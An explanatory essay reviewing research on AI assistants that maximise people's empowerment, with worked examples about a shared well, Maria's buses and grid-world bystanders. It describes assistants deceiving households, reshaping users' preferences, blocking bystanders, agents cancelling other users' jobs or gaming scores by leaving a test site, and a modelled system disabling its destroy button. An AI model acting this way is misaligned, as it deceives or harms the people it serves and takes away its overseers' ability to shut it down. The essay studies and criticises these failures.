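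Suppose ten households share a well during a drought. Each could take more than its share without anyone noticing, but if they all do, the well will run dry. An assistant tells every household that the other nine are checking the water level and will cut off anyone who takes too much, though nobody is checking. The households keep to their shares and the well lasts, so everyone really can do more that summer than if they had known the truth.

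Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for this. They would subtract from the system's reward a measure of how far people's beliefs about each other diverge from the system's own model of how people behave. The system would then have a reason to share its model instead of lying about it. Relative entropy, a standard measure of such divergence, shows how this could work. If a villager thinks there is a 90% chance that her neighbour is checking the well, and the system's model puts it at 50%, the divergence is

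0.9 × log2(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log2(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

If the designers subtract one point for each bit of divergence and nothing else changes, the lie still raises the net score whenever it adds more than 0.53 points before the penalty. A heavier penalty would prevent more lies, but someone has to decide how heavy to make it.

The penalty also misses some false statements. Suppose the assistant tells each household that the others have already agreed to pay for a new pump. Nobody has agreed yet, but each household believes the assistant and agrees as a result. By evening, the households' beliefs match their behaviour, so the penalty has no divergence to measure. It also doesn't cover beliefs about other things, such as whether Maria could manage the walk up from the hills stop.

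Heitzig and Potham doubt that such deception is clearly undesirable, since by assumption it happens only when it increases people's power overall. The households with water might agree, but finding out might change how they feel about the assistant, and would give them less reason to believe its next warning about the well.

### When a system aims at what people want

Capability measures are not alone in rewarding changes to people. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that the same danger affects systems that try to do what people intend. Their argument has four main steps:

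1. Most work on AI safety treats human judgement as a fixed standard outside the system's influence.
2. In reality, people form their intentions under many influences, and a powerful AI system would be one of them.
3. A system that optimises for fulfilling intentions can succeed by reshaping them. Reducing what people are able to control eventually becomes the simplest solution.
4. People have no dependable defence, because they can go on feeling in control when they no longer are.

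None of this requires the system to seek power or misunderstand anyone. Mitelut and colleagues consider agency, roughly a person's capacity to control their own life, hard to preserve even when the AI perfectly understands the person's intentions and values. They conclude that designers should make preserving agency a separate objective. They also want AI systems to take over more of the work of judging how an action would affect people's future agency.

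To support the argument, Mitelut and colleagues simulated people receiving recommendations from learning systems that were truthful and never coerced anyone. Small chance biases could still grow. When the systems could affect people's values, those values changed drastically, even though the systems' influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. Mitelut and colleagues suggest hard limits on how far AI systems may influence values. Simulations in simple environments can show that such drift is possible, but not that systems which follow people's intentions will generally deplete their agency.

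The argument supports measuring capability, because a system that only satisfied wants would not detect the loss. But the choice of measure still matters. Mitelut and colleagues worry about recommendations that gradually concentrate a person's choices on one option. This lowers effective empowerment but leaves maximum empowerment unchanged if the other options remain available. They also propose that a system could be said to pre-empt a person's agency if it predicts the person's choices accurately enough, perhaps more than 30% of the time. By that test, anyone who knows the man who likes the garden well enough to predict his choices pre-empts his agency. But he may be predictable either because someone has manipulated him or because he knows what he likes.

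Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe the problem more formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They let the reward function depend on a person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions and can be changed by the AI's actions. A person can then judge the same event good before the change and bad after it.

In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, but if he came to believe them he would want to see them all the time. Suppose the system maximises Bob's reward as he judges it at each moment. The first conspiracy theory gives a reward of −100, because he still dislikes them, and each later one gives 100. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third, so any system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

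Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such cases and find that each one either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They also point out that we can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is acceptable. A pupil who hates the piano and later loves it might have the same sequence of rewards as Bob, but in the pupil's case the influence can look desirable.

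An agent that maximises Bob's capability doesn't have to decide which of his preferences to satisfy, but it still has an incentive to influence him, because his cognitive state also determines what he does with his options. Like the chatbot users who came to believe in conspiracies, Bob could be converted to new beliefs. Maximising his goal-attainment power would give the agent a reason not to convert him if those beliefs made him less capable, but a reason to do so if they made him unusually organised and determined.

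### Education or manipulation

Some influence on people is welcome, and Carroll and colleagues note that it may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Such influence is hard to separate from manipulation. Three of their objectives correspond roughly to familiar tests: whether the person agreed beforehand, whether they approve afterwards, and how they would have turned out without the intervention.

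A harder version of Maria's case challenges all three. Suppose she takes the bus to her sister's village every Sunday. She knows that route by heart, but the signs for the other three buses confuse her, and if she tried to take one of them, she would board the wrong bus a fifth of the time. She asks her assistant to help her get out more. It teaches her to read the signs, praises her whenever she goes somewhere new, and changes the subject when she mentions her sister. Everything it tells her is true. A year later she divides her Sundays evenly among the four destinations, seldom thinks about her sister, and says she has never been happier.

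Her effective empowerment has risen from 0 to 2 bits, and her goal-attainment power from about 1.55 to 2 bits. Her maximum empowerment has stayed at 2 bits. Both measures that rose are accurate, and neither gives the assistant a reason to regret its actions.

**Consent** gives a sensible answer at first. Maria asked for help in getting out more, which covers the lessons with the signs. She never agreed to care less about her sister, and the idea would have upset her. But judging everything by someone's original wishes can go badly wrong. Carroll and colleagues adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that followed his original wish would push him into poetry and keep him there even after he came to hate it. Similarly, if Bob had already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned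 his preferences, it would keep him believing them and draw him back if he stopped. The same test might stop Maria's assistant from encouraging a solitary walk that she now loves but would have refused at the start.

**Later endorsement** allows both the walk and the cooling towards her sister, because Maria is glad about both afterwards. The test doesn't distinguish a good change from one thorough enough to make her approve of it. Carroll and colleagues describe judging by a person's final preferences as giving a system "carte blanche" to influence them. In Bob's example, this test favours manipulating him even if the system plans only one step ahead.

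**Comparison with no intervention** requires a guess about the year Maria would have had without the assistant. If she would have stayed close to her sister, the comparison shows that the assistant caused the cooling between them. But she also wouldn't have learned to read the signs, so a rule against changing people beyond what would have happened anyway might stop the assistant from teaching her. If the sisters would have drifted apart regardless, the rule might permit the assistant to speed that up.

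Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter combination, which requires every version of the person that the system could bring about to consider its behaviour at least as good as doing nothing. In Maria's case, this works better than any of the tests alone. Both the earlier and the present Maria would choose to be able to read the signs, but only one of them would accept losing interest in her sister. Under the combined test, the assistant may therefore give the lessons but must stop changing the subject.

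This rule is weak because it gives every possible Maria a veto. If the assistant could also have turned her into someone who hated leaving the house, that Maria might object to the lessons. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing may be the only policy that every possible version of the person accepts, as it is in Bob's example.

None of these tests covers how the assistant brought about the change, which is much of why it seems manipulative. If it had told Maria it thought she relied too much on her sister, she could have argued, asked her sister, or decided it was right. Changing the subject worked only because she didn't notice. She might have ended up with the same four Sundays and the same score either way, so someone checking on the assistant would need to read the conversations.

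## Whose capability is measured

Maria's assistant measures only what Maria can do. Suppose that by Friday three of the four Sunday buses have one seat left each, while the fourth, to the market, always has room. The assistant reserves all three seats so that she can wait until Sunday morning to decide. She then has exactly 2 bits of empowerment, as the assistant records. Her neighbour, who had hoped to visit the hills, can now go only to the market, so his empowerment has fallen to 0. Measuring Maria's capability more accurately would not help him.

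### Harm to a bystander

Yang and colleagues studied this problem in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. A bystander is someone who shares the assistant's surroundings but whom it doesn't serve. To decide whether an assistant has disempowered a bystander, they compare it with a reference assistant in the same surroundings, among people who behave by the same rules:

D = J(reference) − J(assistant)

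J is the bystander's effective empowerment with the assistant named in brackets. The assistant disempowers the bystander if D is greater than zero.

The answer depends on what the reference assistant does. If it reserves no seats, Maria's assistant has taken as much as 2 bits of choice from the neighbour. If it reserves seats at random, the neighbour would have lost some of his choice anyway, and D is smaller.

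Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when the bystander must lose empowerment overall. It concerns actions that, compared with the reference, leave the user with more empowerment from then on and the bystander with less. Suppose the assistant takes ten more of these actions than the reference would, after discounting, and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.3 bits. The total loss is at least 3 bits. If everything else the assistant does differently restores at most 2 bits, the bystander ends up at least 1 bit worse off. The proof does little more than add up these losses and gains, so it doesn't show how often an assistant would choose such actions.

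### Disempower-Grid

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a collection of simulated five-by-five grid worlds. Each contains walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander plan routes to their own goal squares. Whoever reaches their goal gets a point and a new goal elsewhere.

The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability. In each layout they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither got any reward for the bystander's empowerment. The reference assistant acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

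| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Helping with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The objective made a statistically significant difference only for the two more capable kinds of assistant. But greater ability didn't steadily make things worse. Among the assistants that maximised empowerment, the rate fell from 56% to 31% once they could move any box from anywhere. Yang and colleagues suggest that, with more ways to help the user, such an assistant is less likely to get in the bystander's way.

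In one of the layouts where bystanders lost most, an assistant that could only push boxes shoved them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode. In another, the assistant used boxes to build a narrow passage and stood in it. In a third, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user's goal never appeared there. Assistants that could freeze people did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

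Some of these rates are less alarming than they look, because the definition counts any loss, however small. If an assistant were as likely to help the bystander as to harm it, about half the layouts would show a loss, and five of the eight rates lie between 43% and 61%. Only the 96% rate clearly indicates an assistant that tends to harm bystanders. The last row is also hard to interpret because its reference is a random assistant, which presumably freezes the bystander now and then, so almost any restraint looks good by comparison.

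The 27% may even depend on an inaccuracy in the measure. The researchers estimated the user's empowerment by simulating three steps in which everyone else moved at random. They think this gave the assistant little reason to freeze the bystander, because the simulated bystander moved whatever the assistant did. If they are right, an exact measure could be worse for bystanders, because it would reward the assistant for the extra control a user gains when nobody else can get in the way.

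Some current language models also interfere with people they don't serve. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated groups of 4 to 16 researchers who each had one AI agent and shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 never did. These agents were working on their users' requests, not maximising a measure of capability.

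With Opus 5, a single agent serving all the users did better than a team of agents that could message one another, achieving 64% of the best possible value compared with the team's 30%. But Paliskara and colleagues found that runs with unconsented interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The total can therefore be high even when one user loses out, so an assistant that serves everyone still needs a fair way to combine their scores.

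### Adding up everyone's power

The simplest way to account for both people is to add their scores. In a further test, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 layouts in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In those 106, the summed objective increased the bystander's empowerment 52% of the time and made no significant difference otherwise. The user reached fewer goals as a result. Yang and colleagues note that the data don't determine how much weight each person should get.

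A plain sum also allows one person's gain to pay for another's ruin. Heitzig and Potham propose a formula that limits this:

P = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξ × I), summed over all people

In the formula, I is each person's goal-attainment power in bits, and ξ, which must be positive, sets how strongly the formula penalises inequality. The formula follows from axioms, as does the measure of individual power. For example, people's names make no difference, someone whose power stays the same has no influence on a decision, and adding an all-powerful person changes nothing. The derivation also needs one of two further axioms, either of which leads to the same formula. Under the first, moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement. Under the second, some losses are too great for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up.

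When ξ = 1 and each person can be sure of attaining any one of n goals, each person contributes 1/n to the sum. A smaller sum means a higher P. Suppose an assistant that serves both Maria and her neighbour can choose the bus timetable, and each of them now has four destinations. The sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so P is 1 bit.

| Timetable | Maria's destinations | Neighbour's destinations | Plain sum of their power | P, with ξ = 1 |
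|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 4 | 4 | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| A | 12 | 3 | 5.17 bits | 1.26 bits |
| B | 12 | 2 | 4.58 bits | 0.78 bits |
| C | 64 | 1 | 6 bits | −0.02 bits |

An assistant that maximised the plain sum would choose timetable C, which leaves the neighbour with no choice. With Heitzig and Potham's formula, it would choose A. If ξ were 3, it would keep the present timetable, because P would be 5 bits under the present timetable and 4.73 bits under A.

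Under timetable A, the neighbour still loses one destination. Because goal-attainment power counts all goals equally, P rises by the same amount whether he loses the bus to the coast or the bus to the hospital where he has dialysis.

### The last choice

Heitzig and Potham's formula gives special protection to a person's last choice. Someone with two options contributes 2^(−ξ) to the sum. Losing one of them raises that contribution to 1, an increase of 1 − 2^(−ξ). Now suppose k other people also have two options each. However much power the assistant gives them, their contributions can only fall to zero, which saves at most k × 2^(−ξ). Their gains can never make up for the loss if

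k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

This protects the person against gains to one other person when ξ = 1, three others when ξ = 2, and seven when ξ = 3.

Heitzig and Potham (2025) chose ξ = 1, which guarantees this protection only between two people. Suppose Maria, her sister and the neighbour each have two options, so the sum is 1.5. If the assistant removes Maria's choice and gives the other two people five options each, the sum falls to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, which counts as an improvement under the formula. Losses are even easier to offset when people have many options. Taking one option from someone can then be offset by giving two more to a person who had equally many, or five more to a person who had twice as many.

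A designer could raise ξ to protect people in larger groups. Protecting one person's last choice against gains to eight billion others would take a ξ of about 33. But then the loss of a hundredth of a bit by one person with 2 bits would outweigh any gain the assistant could bring to two billion people with 3 bits each. Heitzig and Potham admit that some of their axioms may seem extreme, and defend them by appealing to minimal individual rights. This defence is convincing for a person's last choice but much less so for a hundredth of a bit.

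### Who belongs in the sum

The formula needs a list of people. Anyone left off it is unprotected, like the neighbour when the assistant measured only Maria. Including someone with very little power can have a large effect on the sum. With ξ = 1, letting a baby choose between two rattles instead of having only one reduces the sum by 1/2. Giving 32 adults with 64 options each any number of further options would reduce it by less. Leaving babies out would avoid this result but remove their protection. Designers would face a similar decision about people with advanced dementia, and perhaps about animals.

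The number of people matters too. If n people have equal power I, the formula becomes

P = ξ × I − log2 n

With ξ = 1, P is 1 bit for two people with four options each, but only 0.42 bits for three such people. Every new person lowers P, unless that person is all-powerful. Heitzig and Potham assume a fixed set of people, so their model has no births or deaths, but they expect problems with population ethics and with who counts as human once the setting is very large. An assistant that recounted the population every year would treat each birth as a loss and, unless it kept the dead in the sum, each death as a gain. Averaging over the population would remove the penalty for size, but the average would still improve whenever someone with very little power died.

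Heitzig and Potham's long-term score discounts the future, so people who live later count for less. If a step is a year and the discount factor is 0.99, the situation of people a century from now counts 37% as much as the present one. With a factor of 0.95, it counts 0.6% as much. Some discounting may be reasonable within a single life, since many people would rather have a choice now than in ten years. It is harder to justify between generations, because the person who waits and the person who benefits are different people.

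Another version first combines each person's power over a lifetime and then combines the results across people. The discount could then depend on how long each person is likely to live. But the assistant would still need a list of everyone who will ever live, and its own decisions would affect who is born.

### What only a group can do

Some capabilities belong to no individual. Ann's choir can perform a piece in eight parts, which no singer could do alone. If an assistant found all 30 singers attractive alternatives on rehearsal nights, each would have more individual power and P would rise, but so few might turn up that the choir could no longer perform. Adding a performance to each singer's list of possible goals would hardly help. Heitzig and Potham calculate a person's chance of attaining a goal by averaging over whatever the other people might want, so a performance that needs 30 people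 to want the same thing looks very unlikely even before the assistant intervenes.

Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative that measures every possible group's power to attain collective goals. The difficulty is the number of groups, since thirty people can form more than a billion.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) uses a simpler measure, "joint empowerment", which is the empowerment of everyone's actions taken together, as if the group were a single organism. It is never lower than any member's own empowerment. It includes what members can do together but doesn't show who is in control. If two people share four switches, they have 4 bits of joint empowerment whether each controls two switches or one person controls all four.

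Measures of individual capability can fall when agents act together. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* describes a simulated flock of 125 agents, each of which tends to turn the way its neighbours are heading. As the flock lined up, its members gradually lost control over their own direction. When each agent maximised its own empowerment instead, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, which would be a poor result if the flock needed to get somewhere together.

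In another version, 99 agents tried to raise the empowerment of a single leader. They succeeded by lining up with one another, giving up their own freedom of direction to give the leader more, and the leader then moved against them.

### When the AI gains more than people do

An AI system could also gain power itself while it empowers people. Heitzig and Potham expect that their system might inadvertently gain more power than it gives people. For example, it might do research and share all its findings, some of which only it could understand and use. Their formula includes only people, so it neither rewards nor penalises the system's own gain.

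The gap could grow quickly. If people and the system started level, and people gained 1 bit a year while the system gained 3, then after ten years people would have about a thousand times as many options as before and the system about a billion times as many. All the figures would have been correct, and P would have risen every year.

Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem as long as people keep gaining power too. People in this example can do far more than before. But their measured power depends on how the system is expected to behave, and much of it may come from the system's help. They would lose that part if the system stopped helping, and the wider the gap had grown, the harder it would be to make it start again. A limit on an AI system's own measured power may miss power held by other systems.

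## Using the measure without maximising it

An assistant can use a capability score without pushing it as high as possible. Its designers could make it favour higher scores only moderately, or have it keep capability above a minimum while it does something else. They could also weight people's possible goals by how likely they are, or have the assistant leave more decisions to the person.

### Favouring higher scores without insisting on them

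Heitzig and Potham propose soft maximisation, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its score:

Probability of action a is proportional to 2^(β_r × Q(a))

Q(a) is the long-term human power, in bits, that the system expects after action a. β_r sets how strictly the system maximises Q, and is separate from the β that describes how consistently a person chooses. If one action scores one bit higher than another, the system is 2^β_r times as likely to choose it. Given two such actions, the system picks the higher-scoring one 67% of the time with β_r = 1 and 97% with β_r = 5.

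Heitzig and Potham think that their measure will almost certainly miss some subtle but important aspects of power, and that fully maximising it might drive those aspects into a very bad state. The system's model of the world may also be wrong. A high β_r makes the system more likely to take actions that only seem empowering, while a low β_r makes it more likely to take actions that the measure correctly rates as disempowering.

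The scores of Ann's two arts centres differ by one bit. With β_r = 5, her assistant nearly always buys the pass to centre A, and she gets 1.27 a week on average. With β_r = 1, she gets an average of 4, but an assistant that tossed a coin would get her 5.5. The softer rule helps Ann only because it makes the assistant rely less on a misleading score.

The soft rule helps even less when the gap in empowerment is large. The board of useless switches gave a person 5.3 bits more empowerment than the policy that opened the routes to their goals. An assistant that applied the soft rule to empowerment with β_r = 1 would still choose the switches 97.5% of the time. Lowering β_r to 0.1 would reduce this to 59%, but the assistant would then choose the better of two actions one bit apart only 52% of the time, even when the score ranked them correctly.

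Soft maximisation also leads to accidents. Suppose Maria's assistant can either do something useful each day or close her bank account, which would leave her 5 bits worse off. With β_r = 1, it closes the account with probability 1/33 each day, which gives a 60% chance of closure within a month. Soft maximisation therefore suits choices that people can easily reverse.

The rule can still produce useful help. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham trained a system in a small grid where a locked door stood between a simulated person and their goal. The system didn't know the goal, so it treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, with β_r rising from 1 to 5, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. But the grid offered no way to raise the score without helping the person.

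### Capability as a floor

An assistant could pursue some other aim, such as carrying out its user's requests, while keeping people's capability above a floor. Heitzig and Potham suggest requiring that long-term power never decreases, or never falls below its starting level. They also give a more exact rule. With one of their settings at 1, the system may take an action only if

Expected Σ γ^t × 2^(−P_t) ≤ 2^(−P_now) / (1 − γ)

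P_now is people's combined power now, P_t is their combined power t steps after the action, and γ is the discount factor. The right-hand side is what the sum would be if power stayed at its present level forever.

Suppose Maria is the only person affected, she has 2 bits, a step is a week and γ is 0.99. The limit is then 0.25 / 0.01 = 25. A plan that leaves her with 1 bit for a week and 3 bits from then on gives a sum of 12.9, so the assistant may carry it out despite the temporary loss. A plan that gives her 3 bits for ten weeks and 1 bit from then on has a sum of 46.4, so the lasting loss rules it out.

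A floor removes much of the reason to inflate capability. An assistant whose task was to keep Maria's flat in good repair would gain nothing by moving her next to the station, adding trains in new colours or talking her out of wanting things. But a floor at her current level would rule out the cruise with her sister, which permanently reduces her capability by about 0.32 bits. If the floor were £6,000 in savings, she could go. Someone then has to decide how much is enough, as with Nussbaum's minimum thresholds.

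The exact rule also becomes stricter whenever people gain power, because P_now rises. If a new bus route opens, the assistant must count losing that route as a loss to Maria, even if she never uses it. When people lose power for reasons outside the assistant's control, the assistant may have no permitted action left. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a constraint of this kind could be impossible to meet.

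An assistant close to the floor again has a reason to game the measure. Suppose its task is to save Maria money, and selling her car would halve her options, a loss of one bit. The floor forbids the sale by itself, but the assistant could hide the real loss by adding one bit of options she will never use.

A floor on capability also doesn't protect anything else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted attributes still applies to whatever the assistant pursues once it meets the floor, so Maria's company and rest remain at risk unless the designers protect them too.

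### Adding beliefs about what people want

In an ordinary assistance game, a person and a robot act in a shared environment to achieve the person's objective, which the robot doesn't know at the start. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses the example of a person and a robot building a target shape together out of blocks. The robot starts with a probability for each possible target shape and revises these probabilities as it watches which blocks the person places.

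Heitzig and Potham's middle way between this approach and their own, in which the system weights each possible goal by its probability, gives this measure:

Weighted power = log2 Σ p(g) × C(g)^ζ

Here p(g) is the probability that the person has goal g, and C(g) is how reliably they could attain it. If all goals are equally probable, the weighted measure ranks situations exactly as the unweighted one does. If one goal has probability 1, only the chance of attaining that goal matters, and the system becomes an ordinary assistant. Distributions between these extremes give a mixture of the two.

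An assistant can avoid a serious mistake with only a moderate belief about what a person wants. Ann had a 90% chance of attaining one goal and a 50% chance at each of 99 others, and an assistant could raise each of the 99 chances to 60% by making the first goal impossible. With ζ = 2, the weighted measure is higher for leaving things alone once the assistant thinks there is about a 12% probability that the first goal is the one Ann wants.

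Too much confidence causes the opposite problem. Suppose Maria boards the right bus 80% of the time, and her assistant can either keep all four routes or cancel three and make sure she always gets to her sister's village. With ζ = 2, cancelling the routes scores higher once the assistant is more than 64% sure that she wants to see her sister. If it starts at 25% for each destination and sees her take that bus one Sunday, its confidence that she wants to see her sister rises to 80%, and it cancels the other routes.

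Heitzig and Potham propose to control this by adjusting how fast the system learns and unlearns. If the assistant replaces half of its belief with equal probabilities every week, it can never be more than 62.5% sure of any destination. It then keeps all four routes open, no matter how often Maria visits her sister.

Weighting goals deals well with options that nobody wants, but it brings back the risk of guessing wrongly what people want. It can also create a new incentive to change what they want, because the weighted measure, unlike the unweighted one, depends directly on it. If Ann wants a choir place that she has a 50% chance of getting, her score is −2 bits. If the assistant persuades her to want a pottery class that always has room, the score rises to 0.

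The evidence behind an assistant's beliefs about Maria's goals matters too. Based on how chatbot users rated potentially disempowering conversations, Sharma and colleagues warn that systems optimised for short-term user satisfaction may learn to undermine people's long-term empowerment. An assistant that inferred Maria's goals from her approval could therefore become confident about the wrong goals.

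### Leaving decisions to the person

Asking people what they want avoids some of this guesswork. Heitzig and Potham's system asks for confirmation because people sometimes give the wrong instruction. If Maria does so 10% of the time and the system obeys at once, it does the wrong thing 10% of the time.

If it waits for a second, matching instruction, there are three possible results:

- Both instructions are right, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.
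- Both are wrong, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.
- They disagree, with probability 18%, and Maria starts again.

The two instructions eventually match, and when they do, they are wrong only 1 time in 82. The system asks as long as making fewer mistakes is worth the delay.

The best number of confirmations depends on how often the person is wrong. With γ = 0.99, the system asks for none if Maria errs 1% of the time, one if she errs 10% of the time and two if she errs 20% of the time. If half of her instructions are wrong, it again asks for none, because a confirmation would carry no information. A system maximising empowerment would have no reason to ask, since empowerment doesn't account for mistakes.

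A system that cares about Maria's later power also delays irreversible actions, and the same concern can lead it to protect itself from her.

In Heitzig and Potham's model of the pause and destroy buttons, the system weighs the choice that a working button adds against the help that a person loses by pressing it. Suppose Maria has 6 bits with the system's help and 4 bits without it. The pause button adds 1 bit, and both buttons together add 2 bits until she destroys the system. At each step she pauses the system with probability 10% and, if she can, destroys it with probability 1%. With γ at 0.99 and the other settings at 1, we can express each policy's long-term score as the constant level of power that would be equally good:

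| Buttons that work | Equivalent constant power |
|---|---|
| Neither | 6.00 bits |
| Pause only | 6.62 bits |
| Pause and destroy | 4.89 bits |

The system therefore leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button. It would leave both working only if the chance of Maria destroying it were below about 0.1% per step. It would also disable the pause button if she paused it more than about a third of the time.

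Even a useless system would protect itself in this model. If Maria had 4 bits with or without its help, it would still disable the destroy button if she was more than about 0.5% likely to press it at each step. Once she destroys the system, she can no longer choose whether to pause or destroy it, and the measure counts this as a loss. An accurate score doesn't prevent this, because the system correctly calculates that destroying it would leave her with fewer options.

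Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume that it might break down, or turn into an agent that minimises people's power. They suggest this mainly to stop people from becoming too dependent on it. The assumption might also give the system a reason to keep the destroy button working, but only if it judged the risk of corruption high enough. Designers who want people to have the final say would do better to put the off switch beyond the system's control.

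Confirmation also works only for decisions that reach the person. Ann can answer a question about which pass to buy, but she can't review every small choice her assistant makes. Sharma and colleagues suggest that AI assistants periodically check in with their users, which might reveal a gradual change that no single question would cover.

### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

Ellis and colleagues provide the best evidence of what a mild use of empowerment can achieve. Their coding assistant writes only the predictable parts of a program and doesn't search for ways to raise the programmer's score.

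To train it, they took 4,138 problems from a programming competition site, each with a solution written by the language model Gemma-3-27B. They cut each solution at a random point and used the untrained version of the assistant to judge how much of the following text was predictable enough to learn from. The method needed no human ratings and no guess about what any programmer wanted.

The first test used a simulated programmer, also Gemma-3-27B, on 554 competition problems. In each of up to 50 rounds, the assistant suggested code, and the programmer accepted or rejected it and wrote a little more. With a small Llama model as the assistant, the new training led to more than twice the share of problems solved as the strongest alternative. It also did best on a score that subtracts for the text a programmer has to read and write. An untrained assistant limited to very short suggestions had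 a similar acceptance rate in some tests but solved fewer problems, so accepted suggestions do not always help.

In the study with people, 18 participants each worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant came first. The comparison assistant was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens, or word fragments, per suggestion.

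| Result | Trained to empower | Untrained, with a length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions made, per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

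People accepted the new assistant's suggestions at a 31% higher rate, but it made so many fewer that they accepted fewer in total, about 17 each compared with 21. The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance. Participants may also have preferred the new assistant simply because it interrupted them less. The study can't separate this from the benefit of stopping at the right places, because the alternative made longer and more frequent suggestions.

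Even so, the result is encouraging, and it fits the idea of leaving decisions to the person. The assistant had little chance to game anything, since it could only suggest text that the programmer could reject. All the problems were competition exercises, and Ellis and colleagues caution that ordinary code may need a better way of judging what is predictable.

### When the score and success go together

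Capability scores can also track success at real tasks. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimated how much influence language model agents had over their surroundings while browsing websites or using software tools. This is the agent's own effective empowerment, not a user's. The researchers calculated it from records of what the agents did and saw, without using the goals or results, and compared it with how well the agents did their tasks.

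On three of four kinds of website, the rank correlation between empowerment and task reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. On shopping sites the two had no clear relationship, possibly because the tasks depended on reasoning about prices. The correlation across all the websites together was 0.39.

The exceptions show how an agent could raise the score without doing its task:

- One model, Qwen2.5-32B, did badly on a copy of the discussion site Reddit but had high empowerment. In 40% of its attempts it had left the test site for the real internet, where it could reach many irrelevant pages.
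- In a test of customer service for a shop, where no model succeeded more than 7% of the time, smaller models had higher empowerment than larger ones. They invented invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages.

These agents were trying to do their tasks, and nobody rewarded them for empowerment. An agent trained to maximise empowerment would have a reason to look for more irrelevant pages and error messages. Song and colleagues warn that optimising for empowerment could encourage gaming and unsafe exploration, and recommend using the measure alongside measures of task success.

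Even a strong correlation between a plan's score and its worth is not enough. Suppose an assistant has 100 plans. For 99 of them, the score in bits equals what the plan is worth to the person, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The last plan scores 11 but is worth nothing. The correlation between score and worth is 0.93, yet a maximiser always chooses the worthless plan. A soft maximiser chooses it about 90% of the time with β_r = 5 and 12% of the time with β_r = 1.

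Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested how well different measures agree on the single best state. In only 58% of cases in their random environments, the state with the most empowerment was also the state where outcomes revealed most about the person's goal. The disagreements were usually small, since the state that revealed most was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment. But these small environments had no useless switches, so they were a weak test of the measures.

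They recommend using one such measure to monitor a system, not to train it, because rewarding a system for scoring well on a measure corrupts the measure. Their monitor compares how often users get what they were trying to get with how often they would get it by chance. If users have four equally likely goals and succeed 90% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, the outcomes carry at least 1.37 of a possible 2 bits of information about what users wanted. A service that always gave people one of the things they didn't want would also score above zero, so whoever runs the monitor must check that people succeed more often than chance.

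Song and colleagues' measure could also be used to monitor agents. In one test, an agent had to find a password before it could use a website's administration tools, and its estimated empowerment rose when it entered valid login details. A sudden rise could alert people that an agent has gained access to something, even if nobody had listed that kind of access in advance.

Stronger evidence would come from training capable systems on these measures and checking whether people were better off. The lunar lander copilot and the assistants in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* were trained on versions of empowerment, and both produced failures, but in small simulated worlds. Heitzig and Potham plan to develop methods for estimating their measure in larger settings, and call for tests with real people where safety is at stake. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have a companion study of the behaviour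 each measure encourages when a system maximises it, including how a system could game goal-attainment power by choosing which goals to count.
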